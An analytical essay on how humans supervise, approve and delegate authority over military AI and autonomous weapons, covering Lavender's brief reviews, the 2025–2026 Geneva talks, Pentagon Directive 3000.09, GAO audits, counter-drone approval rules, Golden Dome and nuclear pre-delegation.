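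The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as a database "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and called the report's figures baseless. No public record shows which account is correct.

If the figures are right, the 20 seconds per name resulted mostly from how the army chose to staff the work, not from the enemy. Seven desks staffed round the clock could have checked all 37,000 names in 37 days at ten minutes each, though some targets would have moved in the meantime.

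The length of a check also matters less than which errors it can catch. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, reviewers who rejected bad advice as often as Skitka's students did, about 35% of the time, would approve 65 of the wrong ones. Those students could check the advice against accurate instruments. An officer who checks only whether the target is a man would catch fewer errors, because a civilian man wrongly marked as a militant would pass that check.

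The Israeli military's description of the system as a database that aids analysis could be accurate even if supervision is poor, because the analysis it aids can take only 20 seconds. A record of how many recommendations officers rejected, and why, would be a better defence.

### Judgment or control?

Governments mostly agree that people should keep a role in attacks, but argue about whether to call it judgment, oversight or control. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". NATO's principles for military AI, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. British military rules from November 2024 refer to "appropriate human oversight". A broader British policy combines the competing terms, seeking "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement".

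Campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". The Cove attributes it to 42 states that issued a joint statement in Geneva in September 2025. A December 2025 draft from the UN talks there used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

Whether the requirement is for human judgment or human control makes a practical difference. A commander can exercise judgment once, before launch, but control has to last until the weapon has finished operating. An officer who studies an area carefully and then sends in a drone to search for targets there for six hours without radio contact has exercised judgment but given up most of the control.

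In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the US Military Academy's Lieber Institute. The United States argues that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, that fixed standards would handicap its forces against enemies who ignore them, and that no single threshold suits every weapon. The last point is right, because a gun defending a ship from drones needs less human input during an attack than a loitering munition over a city. But a standard can require information, time and a means of stopping the attack in every case, and still vary how much it requires.

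The Geneva draft did not require constant manual control. The Lieber Institute article also argues that a rigid rule could force operators to stay in constant manual mode, which would be a strong objection to a draft that did require it.

"Meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", and a 20-second check could satisfy either standard. The detailed rules matter more. Directive 3000.09, for instance, requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Those requirements would have helped the Patriot and Vincennes crews.

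### The Geneva talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on elements of a possible agreement.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December 2025 draft, came close to setting out the conditions for real supervision. Under the draft, states should limit which types of target a weapon can attack by itself, for how long, over what area and how many times. They should train operators in the weapon's limits and counter automation bias. They should also ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can disable itself. The "and/or" would allow a weapon that nobody can deactivate, provided it can disable itself. A shutdown timer would limit the damage, but the weapon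 could still attack a wrongly identified target before the timer runs out.

A later draft, from July 2026, also called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to keep these words. The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. These objects stay military, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the afternoon. Restricting targets in this way makes the machine's task easier, so less depends on a supervisor catching its mistakes.

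The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that on 3 September the chair offered a reworded paragraph on predictability and explainability. In another United Nations transcript, one delegation made a good case for keeping such terms with a qualifier, saying that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September without the terms. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) attributes the weakening of the text to a few states, including Russia and the United States. The final report still affirmed that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, but it no longer described what a supervisor would need to know about the machine.

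Governments also disagreed about what the remaining words meant. Türkiye put on record that they set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript. The following week, Russia called human control important but said that states should choose its forms and methods themselves, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. Russia had sounded less supportive in 2023, when one of its diplomats said that other delegations put human control first and that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different", as Hiebert recalls in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

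In October, 163 states voted at the UN General Assembly for negotiations on rules. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China was among nine that abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The treaty's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia held up the agenda on the first day by objecting to observers taking part. The United States wanted non-binding guidelines drafted over five years, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, instead proposed starting treaty negotiations.

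The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that experts will have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, and the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Reports differ on where France and Germany stood. IBTimes UK lists them among the countries that wanted a timetable for binding rules, while RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which summarises The Guardian, lists them among those that preferred a non-binding agreement.

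The main military powers have not backed non-binding texts either. Hiebert notes that only 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration at the latest summit on responsible military AI, in Spain, and that the United States, China, Russia and Israel did not. National rules will therefore mainly determine what counts as enough control until at least 2028.

### The American targeting doctrine of April 2026

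In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces choose what to attack. The Pentagon did not publish the document, but Bloomberg News obtained a copy and described it in a June report, which NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future predicts a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

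The same document tells forces to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but provides none. Commanders remain responsible whatever tools they use.

The Pentagon replied to Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The reply does not quite contradict the doctrine, because it concerns present systems and the chapter concerns future ones. But the Pentagon did not say which decisions are critical, and its directive does not require a human in the loop. The reply therefore describes current practice, which the Pentagon could change without breaking any rule it has published.

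### What fails first as tempo rises

As the tempo rises, independent checking will probably fail first if the radio link still works. Consulting a second source may take minutes and approving only a second, so a hurried officer can skip the check and still approve. The officer then loses the competence to doubt, because someone who has stopped looking at other evidence has no grounds for refusing. The formal power to stop an attack can survive almost any tempo, so the presence of a human in the loop is a poor measure of control. An armed force can report that a human is in the loop long after that person has stopped checking anything. Jamming reverses the order because it can immediately remove the power to stop an attack, even in a slow operation with plenty of well-informed staff.

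Moving from approval to monitoring also changes the mistake a supervisor must avoid. For an approving officer, it is accepting a bad recommendation, while for a monitor it is missing a problem that the machine may not have flagged. In the 2000 study of pairs and individuals, training about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second. If that holds for soldiers, the change foreseen in the targeting doctrine would leave supervisors more exposed to the kind of error that training did not reduce.

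Armed forces could directly measure how well officers catch targeting errors as the tempo rises. Airport security managers insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A headquarters could likewise plant known errors among the targets in an exercise, raise the tempo, and record when its officers stop finding them.

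## Who approves a system before it is fielded

Approving a weapon and ordering an attack with it are separate powers. Officials who approve a weapon decide, usually long before any battle, that units may have it for certain purposes. The commander who orders an attack, not these officials, picks the target, but may use only an approved weapon and only for its approved purposes.

Approval matters more as fighting speeds up, because people can still take their time deciding whether to approve a system. A ship's crew may have 20 seconds to deal with a missile, while the officials who approved the ship's gun could take months to decide.

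### The two reviews

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. For smaller programmes, formal development starts once a preliminary design has passed review. Fielding means making the weapon available for real operations, not just for tests or exercises.

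| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine allow for it |
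| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Failures | The design makes them rarer and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in data, surroundings and use |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have done a full review |

The first review therefore deals mostly with designs and plans, and the second with evidence. Before fielding, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, such as a drone attacking farm lorries.

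The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for the risk of unintended attacks to fall to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and explains that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. This is sensible, but it leaves the three officials to decide how many unintended attacks are acceptable.

An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. A drone approved for hunting missile launchers in a desert would presumably need new reviews before it could hunt radar trucks in a forest. Retraining it on more pictures of the same launchers probably would not count as a substantial change, although it could still alter the drone's behaviour unexpectedly. The directive calls for further testing after software changes,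 but if engineers update the software every week, it matters who decides which updates are substantial. The service that wants the weapon makes that decision initially. A Pentagon working group will advise on whether a system needs senior review, but only when a service or agency asks.

### Exemptions and waivers

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review if they have no mode meant for autonomous use. Three kinds of autonomous weapon are also exempt, all restricted to attacking equipment, not people. The first is supervised weapons that defend occupied bases and crewed ships or vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks. The second is supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed boats on operations. The third is weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, which would include some jammers.

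The exemption for bases and crewed ships fits the argument from speed, since their defenders may have only seconds to act and lives depend on the result. The reason for exempting uncrewed boats is less clear. The boat in the strait that fires on anything within one kilometre could be exempt if it fired only at equipment and an operator ashore could stop it in time. Even a full review might have missed the danger, because the officials would have had to guess what rules the other navy had given its boats.

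Exempt weapons must still undergo testing and legal review. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way the exemptions do not cover. For example, a commander whose unit received Altius drones as semi-autonomous weapons could not let them choose their own targets without that approval.

Any of the four officials involved in the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not define urgent need or specify when a waiver expires. As the directive is worded, a waiver removes the senior review but not the services' separate duties to test the weapon and check that it is lawful.

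The directive does not ban offensive autonomous weapons. Just Security infers that the United States does not currently authorise any, but notes that the Pentagon has not said so directly. The same article mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis. If the jet skis were eventually to choose and attack targets themselves, they would need both approvals or a waiver.

### The 90-day revision

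NSPM-11 set a deadline of 3 September 2026 for updating the directive, but no revised version was public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the text without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine in April. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviews described above have changed.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had worried about the deadline from the start. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked six questions and requested answers within two weeks. He asked, among other things, how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces, whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether anyone was working specifically on preventing civilian harm.

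Gallego's most original concern was that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident. For example, an adversary could trick a hastily fielded American drone into killing civilians near a base abroad. The host government might then close the base, which could hurt the United States more than losing the drone. The current reviews treat outside interference as a technical matter of security and testing. Gallego's concern suggests that reviewers should also consider where a failure would happen and who would benefit.

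*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published by NOTUS, reports that Gallego had still received no reply about a week later. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop. This misdescribes the 2023 text, which sets out how to approve weapons that attack without further human input.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried than Gallego and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first. Armed forces have strong reasons to reject a weapon that misses its targets or kills their own troops. They have less incentive to reject one that endangers foreign civilians, so military self-interest addresses only some of Gallego's questions.

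### Is software that proposes targets a weapon?

The directive covers only weapon systems, so a program that ranks targets for an officer may not need any of these approvals, even if a headquarters uses it to choose hundreds of targets a day.

In their CSIS proposal to extend the definition to software, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that a rule about munitions misses the software in which the decision to strike is increasingly made. NSPM-11 partly supports their argument, because it requires people to be able to monitor and correct AI systems as well as the munitions those systems direct.

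Tan, writing in Just Security, would keep the existing definitions but tighten them. Tan wants the Pentagon to say how narrowly an operator must define a "specific target group" and how it would classify AI that advises commanders or carries out multi-step plans. The two positions are closer than they appear, since Tan also expects autonomy to lie more in networks of connected systems and less in single weapons.

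Two hypothetical programs illustrate the difficulty. The first ranks 300 targets, and an officer studies and approves each one. The second also assigns a drone to each target and launches it unless the officer objects within 30 seconds.

The second program should need a review, but the current directive does not clearly require one. The drone is not semi-autonomous, because the directive defines an operator as a person and no person selected the target. The drone does not select the target itself either, so it counts as autonomous only if it and the program together form one weapon system. Bondar and Mande's definition would settle the question. Tan's clarification could too, depending on what the Pentagon wrote.

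The first program is harder to classify because Bondar and Mande's definition conflicts with their explanation of that definition. The definition leaves the program out because a person intervenes before every attack. But they also say the directive should cover any military software agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which would include the first program and perhaps one that only labels buildings on a map.

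The narrower version is better for deciding which systems need three senior officials' signatures. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that Pentagon officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department by February 2026. If a quarter of those could contribute to a kill, the three signatories would face about 190 reviews across both stages. They would probably either delay everything or start signing files they had barely read, which is the same problem as the 20-second check, but at a much higher rank.

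Still, a bad targeting recommendation can kill the same people as a faulty drone, so this software needs some check before units rely on it. The Pentagon could apply the directive's testing and training requirements without requiring senior officials to sign off. Tests would measure how often the software is wrong about realistic targets and how many of its errors officers catch. Gallego's first question covered friendly fire caused by software recommendations as well as by weapons.

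The gap is becoming more important. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that in June the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. The department's AI chief said it would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". If that is accurate, the network is probably not an autonomous weapon system and would not need the senior review.

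### What the auditors found

Software outside the directive still comes under the Pentagon's Responsible AI guidance, which consists of ethical principles from 2020, six broad tenets from 2021 and a 2022 plan with 64 tasks. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance, and the services and agencies are supposed to carry it out. The tenets have less force than the directive. Alissa Czyz, who led the GAO's review, described the document behind them as "a memo, right, at the end of the day" in an NPR story published by KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

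The GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Some of the projects were for recognising targets automatically. Six of the ten said they had identified risks in using their project in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project's output after deployment. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the tenets.

The six teams that found risks may be better prepared than the four that found none, because every tool that recognises targets will sometimes be wrong and it helps to know how. Those four may have had simpler projects, or may not have looked hard enough. The uncertainty about monitoring is more troubling, because a tool that worked in testing can fail when the enemy changes its camouflage.

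The survey ran from June to August 2025, and the GAO cautioned that ten projects cannot represent the whole department, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage. All ten teams had taken at least one step towards governing their project, and nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to do so.

The state of the central office is harder to excuse. By February 2026 its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts, or one person for every 126 reported uses of AI. The division is supposed to help the people who review projects, though it does not review every project itself. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that a council where different parts of the Pentagon could discuss problems did not meet from late 2024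 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the Pentagon said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during the gap. In April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were unfinished.

The Pentagon also moved its AI office down the hierarchy in August 2025. The office's chief used to report directly to the Deputy Secretary and now comes under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to the GAO. That under secretary sets research priorities and also approves autonomous weapons before development. An AI chief with doubts about a weapon could therefore be advising against a project that their own superior is promoting.

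The GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ. Officials had told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the reorganisation.

### Delay as a risk

Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum, signed on 28 September and released on 2 October, responds to the opposite concern, that approval takes too long. Unauthorised drone flights at American bases have surged, and commanders have sometimes waited months for permission to use equipment against them. Officials who handle such requests must now treat delay as an operational risk, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026).

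ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the rules for approving counter-drone systems. If an official has not answered a request within 30 days, the request is not automatically approved, and the requester must notify the Secretary's office. Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review that another service has done for the same system and use, unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim approval while the longer paperwork continues.

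Much of this is reasonable. Suppose a base has a 1% chance each month of suffering a serious drone attack that a new jammer would prevent. Three more months of testing would then carry about a 3% risk of such an attack, and a cautious reviewer would take that into account. But if the testing would also remove a 2% chance that the jammer disrupts an airliner's navigation, the choice depends on how much worse that disruption would be than the attack. The memorandum does instruct commanders to weigh both the risk of delay and the risk of using the equipment.

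However, its paperwork favours approval. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation. The task force's spokesman said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy". *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected copy of the memorandum, dated 5 November, tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". An official with doubts may find it easier to approve a marginal system than to explain a refusal to people whose job is to remove obstacles.

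The corrected copy also sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The earlier version had named a deputy general counsel instead, who would also have helped to coordinate a "fielding review", a line the corrected copy omits. The changes give the task force, which wants faster approvals, a larger part in handling legal advice. They may be only administrative, however, and do not show that anyone has abolished the review.

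The memorandum covers counter-drone equipment and does not change the rules on operational use. It should seldom conflict with Directive 3000.09, which already exempts many jammers and supervised base defences from senior review. Whether the Pentagon should extend the same approach to other weapons is harder to decide. The directive sets no deadline for its reviewers, and a rule that sent overdue cases to the Secretary would speed up reviews without removing anyone's power to refuse approval. Interim approval would be much riskier for a drone that seeks out and attacks people than for a sensor or a jammer, which a unit can switch off if it causes trouble.

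Reusing old reviews also depends on what officials count as the same use. A jammer that proved safe on a desert range may be dangerous at a base beside a civilian airport. The rule works only if officials treat a new location as a material change, even when the hardware is identical.

### Putting the review into law

The Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own rules, but it would need Congress to change a statute. In a letter on 21 September, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons said they feared that agencies had put faster adoption of AI ahead of effective governance, according to Military Times. Reed has called on Congress to set clearer limits.

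The Senate's version of the defence authorisation bill for 2027 would stop the military from using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, and from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", NOTUS reported in June. It would also write parts of Directive 3000.09's testing procedure into law for fully autonomous weapons, and require the Pentagon to give Congress details of AI safety testing and reports of incidents. The bill had not reached the Senate floor at the time of that report.

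The clause on planning attacks is broader than the directive in that it applies to what people do with AI, so it could cover a program that only ranks targets, even if no one calls it a weapon. But like the directive, the bill leaves human judgment undefined. The duty to share test results may have more effect, because it would let people outside the Pentagon see some of the evidence behind an approval.

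Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months. That is a good reason to keep technical standards in a directive the Pentagon reviews every year, but a weaker reason to oppose a law on who must approve a weapon and who must see the test results, because those duties do not depend on how the software works.

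## Who may order an attack, and how far that power can be delegated

Approval lets a unit have a weapon, but someone must still order or permit an attack with it. This power, called engagement authority, starts with a country's political leader and passes down the chain of command, usually further when there is less time to ask for permission. Using an autonomous weapon goes beyond this delegation, because nobody decides on the particular target at the time of the attack.

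### From the President to the officer who approves a strike

In the United States, the President orders an operation and the Secretary of Defense approves its rules of engagement. Commanders start from a standing set of rules and add measures to suit the operation. The Department of Defense (2023) released a censored copy of the 2005 standing rules after a Freedom of Information request.

The standing rules allow attacks on two grounds. Commanders have the right and the duty to defend their unit against a hostile act or a demonstration of hostile intent, such as an aircraft diving at a ship. They may also attack a force on sight once the proper authority has declared it hostile. A machine can apply a declaration more easily than it can judge intent, because the declaration depends on what the target is. The rules state that "no list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent". The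 navy whose boats fire on anything within a kilometre defines it by distance alone.

Outside American territory, the rules let commanders use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted it or reserved the decision. If the current version still says this, a commander who receives an approved autonomous weapon may need no further permission to use it for its approved purposes. Deveraux (2026) identifies the use of lethal autonomous weapons as a gap in Pentagon policy and proposes rules on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability to fill it.

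A combatant commander could personally approve a strike on the truck carrying the missile launcher, or delegate the decision to the general running the air campaign or a duty officer in that general's headquarters. The level of approval required often depends on how many civilians the strike might kill. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and got approval for all of them. Commanders may have dropped the weaker cases before seeking approval, but requiring approval from a more senior official does not guarantee a stricter check.

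### Weapons hold, tight and free

Air defenders have long given advance permission to fire, a practice known as pre-delegation. Under *JP 3-01*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2017 joint doctrine on air and missile defence, the commander of the whole force normally gives engagement authority to an area air defence commander. That officer can pass it to regional and sector commanders, who can pass it to a battalion or a single firing unit.

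How far the power to order an attack is delegated depends on the target. Short-range units can usually decide for themselves to shoot at drones and cruise missiles, and larger missile batteries can do the same against ballistic missiles. Authority to shoot at enemy aircraft normally stays with a sector commander or someone higher. This makes sense because a ballistic missile leaves little time to respond and follows a path that few friendly objects share, while an unknown aircraft might be an airliner.

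The area commander also issues a weapons control status. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01*, its 2020 air-defence manual, defines three.

| Status | What a unit may attack |
|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a superior's order |
| Weapons tight | Only targets identified as hostile |
| Weapons free | Anything not positively identified as friendly |

A change from weapons tight to weapons free lets a unit shoot down unidentified aircraft, which it previously had to leave alone.

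Each status applies to a stated area and period, and a commander can limit it to certain weapons, heights or types of aircraft. A base might be weapons free for small drones below 300 metres until dawn, and weapons tight for everything else. Headquarters can still intervene. An "engage hold" order stops a Patriot battery in automatic mode from attacking a specified target, and a "hold fire" order requires a unit to stop shooting and, if possible, to keep missiles already in flight from hitting.

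If a unit loses all contact with headquarters, its commander takes over responsibility for firing, under the existing rules and the last status received. The Army calls this "autonomous operations", but "autonomous" here describes the human commander, not the weapon.

A system that assigns authority to fire by category can let the wrong people decide if a person or software picks the wrong category. In 2003, Patriot's software classified the British Tornado as a missile heading for the battery. This made the case look like self-defence, so the crew could fire without asking anyone.

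### When the order is for a machine

An officer who pre-delegates an attack to an autonomous weapon gives an order much like a weapons control status, specifying an area, a time, a class of target and conditions. The order might allow drones to attack vehicles carrying missile launchers in a particular valley between two and four in the morning, provided they detect no people within 100 metres.

Under weapons free, a battery commander may shoot at an unidentified aircraft but can still wait if something looks wrong. A machine with the same permission will shoot whenever its conditions are met, unless someone has programmed it to hold back. An officer who sets a machine's limits therefore has to anticipate the doubts a human subordinate might have had on the spot.

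The Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy distinguishes legal authority, which an autonomous weapon does not hold, from the weapon's "permission state", meaning the actions its software will carry out without fresh human input. Suppose jamming cuts a loitering munition's communications link and the software correctly narrows its permissions. If the link then returns for a few seconds, the software could wrongly treat this as a recovery and widen them again. An enemy who can jam the link might cause this deliberately. A safer design would narrow permissions automatically but require a person to widen them.

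### Can people order attacks they cannot foresee?

The case for calling this a human order is that commanders have long used weapons without knowing exactly whom they would hit. An artillery officer who shells a trench cannot name the soldiers in it, and a navy that lays mines does not know which ship will arrive. In both cases a person decided to use force within limits and is responsible for that decision. The Army manual says that commanders may delegate authority but not responsibility.

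The objection is that the artillery officer knows where the shells will land, while the officer who sends drones into the valley does not know which vehicles they will find, where, or what will be beside them. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) notes that war crimes are hard to attribute to people who had little or no control over the weapon's targeting. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* adds that software following rules people wrote months earlier may act before any accountable person can reconstruct the decision.

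The objection is serious, but it applies more to some orders than to others. An officer who cannot foresee a particular mistake may still be able to estimate how many mistakes to expect. Suppose the drones search 100 square kilometres for two hours, examine 200 civilian vehicles and, on average, mistake one in 1,000 for a launcher. They will make an average of 0.2 wrong attacks per mission, or one every five missions. If the officer expands the search to 500 square kilometres and six hours, and traffic stays just as heavy, the same drones will examine 3,000 vehicles and make about three wrong attacks, 15 times as many, provided that they carry enough warheads.

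To make this estimate, an officer needs an error rate measured in similar conditions. The estimate also does not cover whether a school bus will be next to a real launcher, which matters because the law requires attackers to weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Both problems are easier with a small area, a short period and a target that civilians do not drive. When an officer sets limits this tight and knows the error rate, it is fair to call the result a human order. The description hardly fits an order to attack anything that looks military in a city for a week, even though a human gave it.

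Some analysts want a person to approve every attack. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* would give machines more freedom in gathering intelligence but require immediate human approval for designating and engaging targets. That would rule out Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which can destroy Russian drones without a person approving each interception. *Human vs. Machine*, a Cipher Brief article about Ukraine's front line, argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. Ukraine's case is strong because the interceptor attacks uncrewed aircraft. A mistaken interception will usually destroy only a machine, though debris can hurt people below.

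Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before a lethal autonomous attack, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for time-critical defence. Five seconds is too short to check a target before approving an attack. Because the proposal already excludes time-critical defence, Congress could require much longer in other cases.

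### Golden Dome: who may fire from orbit?

Golden Dome is a planned American missile defence system. Its programme manager, General Michael Guetlein, expects it to cost about $185 billion through 2035. It may include interceptors in orbit that would destroy missiles in the boost phase, while their engines are still burning. According to the physics talk *The "Golden Dome"* (2026), these interceptors are meant to hit missiles before they can use countermeasures that make later interception harder. Interceptors on land, at sea or in the air cannot reach missiles that early from safe positions.

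The boost phase lasts three to five minutes, according to The Cipher Brief, but a person would have much less time to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Suppose satellites need 45 seconds to detect and track a missile, and an interceptor averages 5 km a second. Against a missile that burns for three minutes, an interceptor launched as soon as tracking is complete could travel 675 km before the burn ends. If a person takes 30 seconds to decide, it could travel only 525 km.

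More satellites could make up for the reach lost during the decision. The area one interceptor can cover grows with the square of its reach, so allowing 30 seconds to decide would require roughly 1.65 times as many interceptors ((675 ÷ 525)²). Against a missile that burns for five minutes, the figure is about 1.28. These figures are rough because real interceptors take time to accelerate and follow curved paths. Even so, whether a person has time to decide depends partly on how many interceptors a government is willing to buy.

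General Guetlein said in September that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more automation as the threat accelerates (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*). This change resembles moving from weapons hold towards weapons free. The Pentagon has not said publicly who could order that shift, or who could order an interceptor to fire.

According to a Department of War (2026) release, Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, has set up Joint Task Force Gold as Golden Dome's operational arm. Space Command, which runs military operations in space, also expects a role. Its commander wants the new capabilities to "nest right into our overall command-and-control system", Aerospace America reports. In the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors* (2025), a speaker said the two commands were still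 working out who was responsible in space. If each command thought the other was in charge, they would not have time to correct the mistake during a three-minute launch.

Major General Mark Piper, a senior operations officer at the joint US-Canadian air-defence command, wants a network that responds in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. That speed could help software match hundreds of interceptors to hundreds of missiles. Gopalaswamy and Dant say this task leaves no time for a human to decide on each shot. Speed matters much less for the decision to start shooting, since detection alone may take tens of seconds. A person could make one decision about the whole attack while the software works out the individual shots.

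That one decision would still be difficult, because a rocket carrying a satellite or astronauts can look much like a missile soon after launch, and a boost-phase interceptor would usually hit its target over or near the country that launched it. An order given in advance should therefore name the launch areas and the crisis it applies to, and expire unless someone renews it.

The need may not be immediate. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026) reports that orbital interceptors are no longer essential to the programme, because they may cost too much. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that the first phase, due by 2028, will mostly connect systems the Pentagon already owns. An intercontinental missile spends about 20 minutes coasting through space, so people will have more time to decide whether to use existing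 ground-based interceptors.

### Nuclear weapons

Today only the US President may order a nuclear attack, and nobody else has to agree. But during the Cold War, presidents gave some commanders that power in advance. In 1956 Dwight Eisenhower authorised the use of nuclear weapons to defend the United States against bombers. By the end of 1959 senior commanders also had instructions allowing them to retaliate for a nuclear attack if they could not reach the President in time. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, has published many of the declassified records.

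These records show how orders written in advance can go wrong. In October 1968, Lyndon Johnson's advisers reviewed the instructions for responding to an attack if the President was dead or missing. The instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked and even if the attack was an accident. Johnson changed them. People would have carried out every step of the old plan, so human control alone would not have prevented a war with a country that had not attacked.

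The Soviet Union went further towards automation with Perimeter, which it introduced in the 1980s to ensure retaliation if its leaders were killed. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), designers considered a fully automatic version but built one that left the launch to officers in a bunker. The officers could launch if the leaders had activated the system, contact with them had been lost and sensors had detected nuclear explosions. Like the American instructions, this was conditional pre-delegation, but machines checked some of the conditions.

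In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress declared as policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a President's nuclear decision. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither text would prevent a president from delegating the decision to a general again, because a general is human. Nor does either keep AI out of the warning systems that leaders use to judge whether an attack is under way. A president who has a few minutes to respond to a false warning may start a war by mistake even though a human controls the launch.

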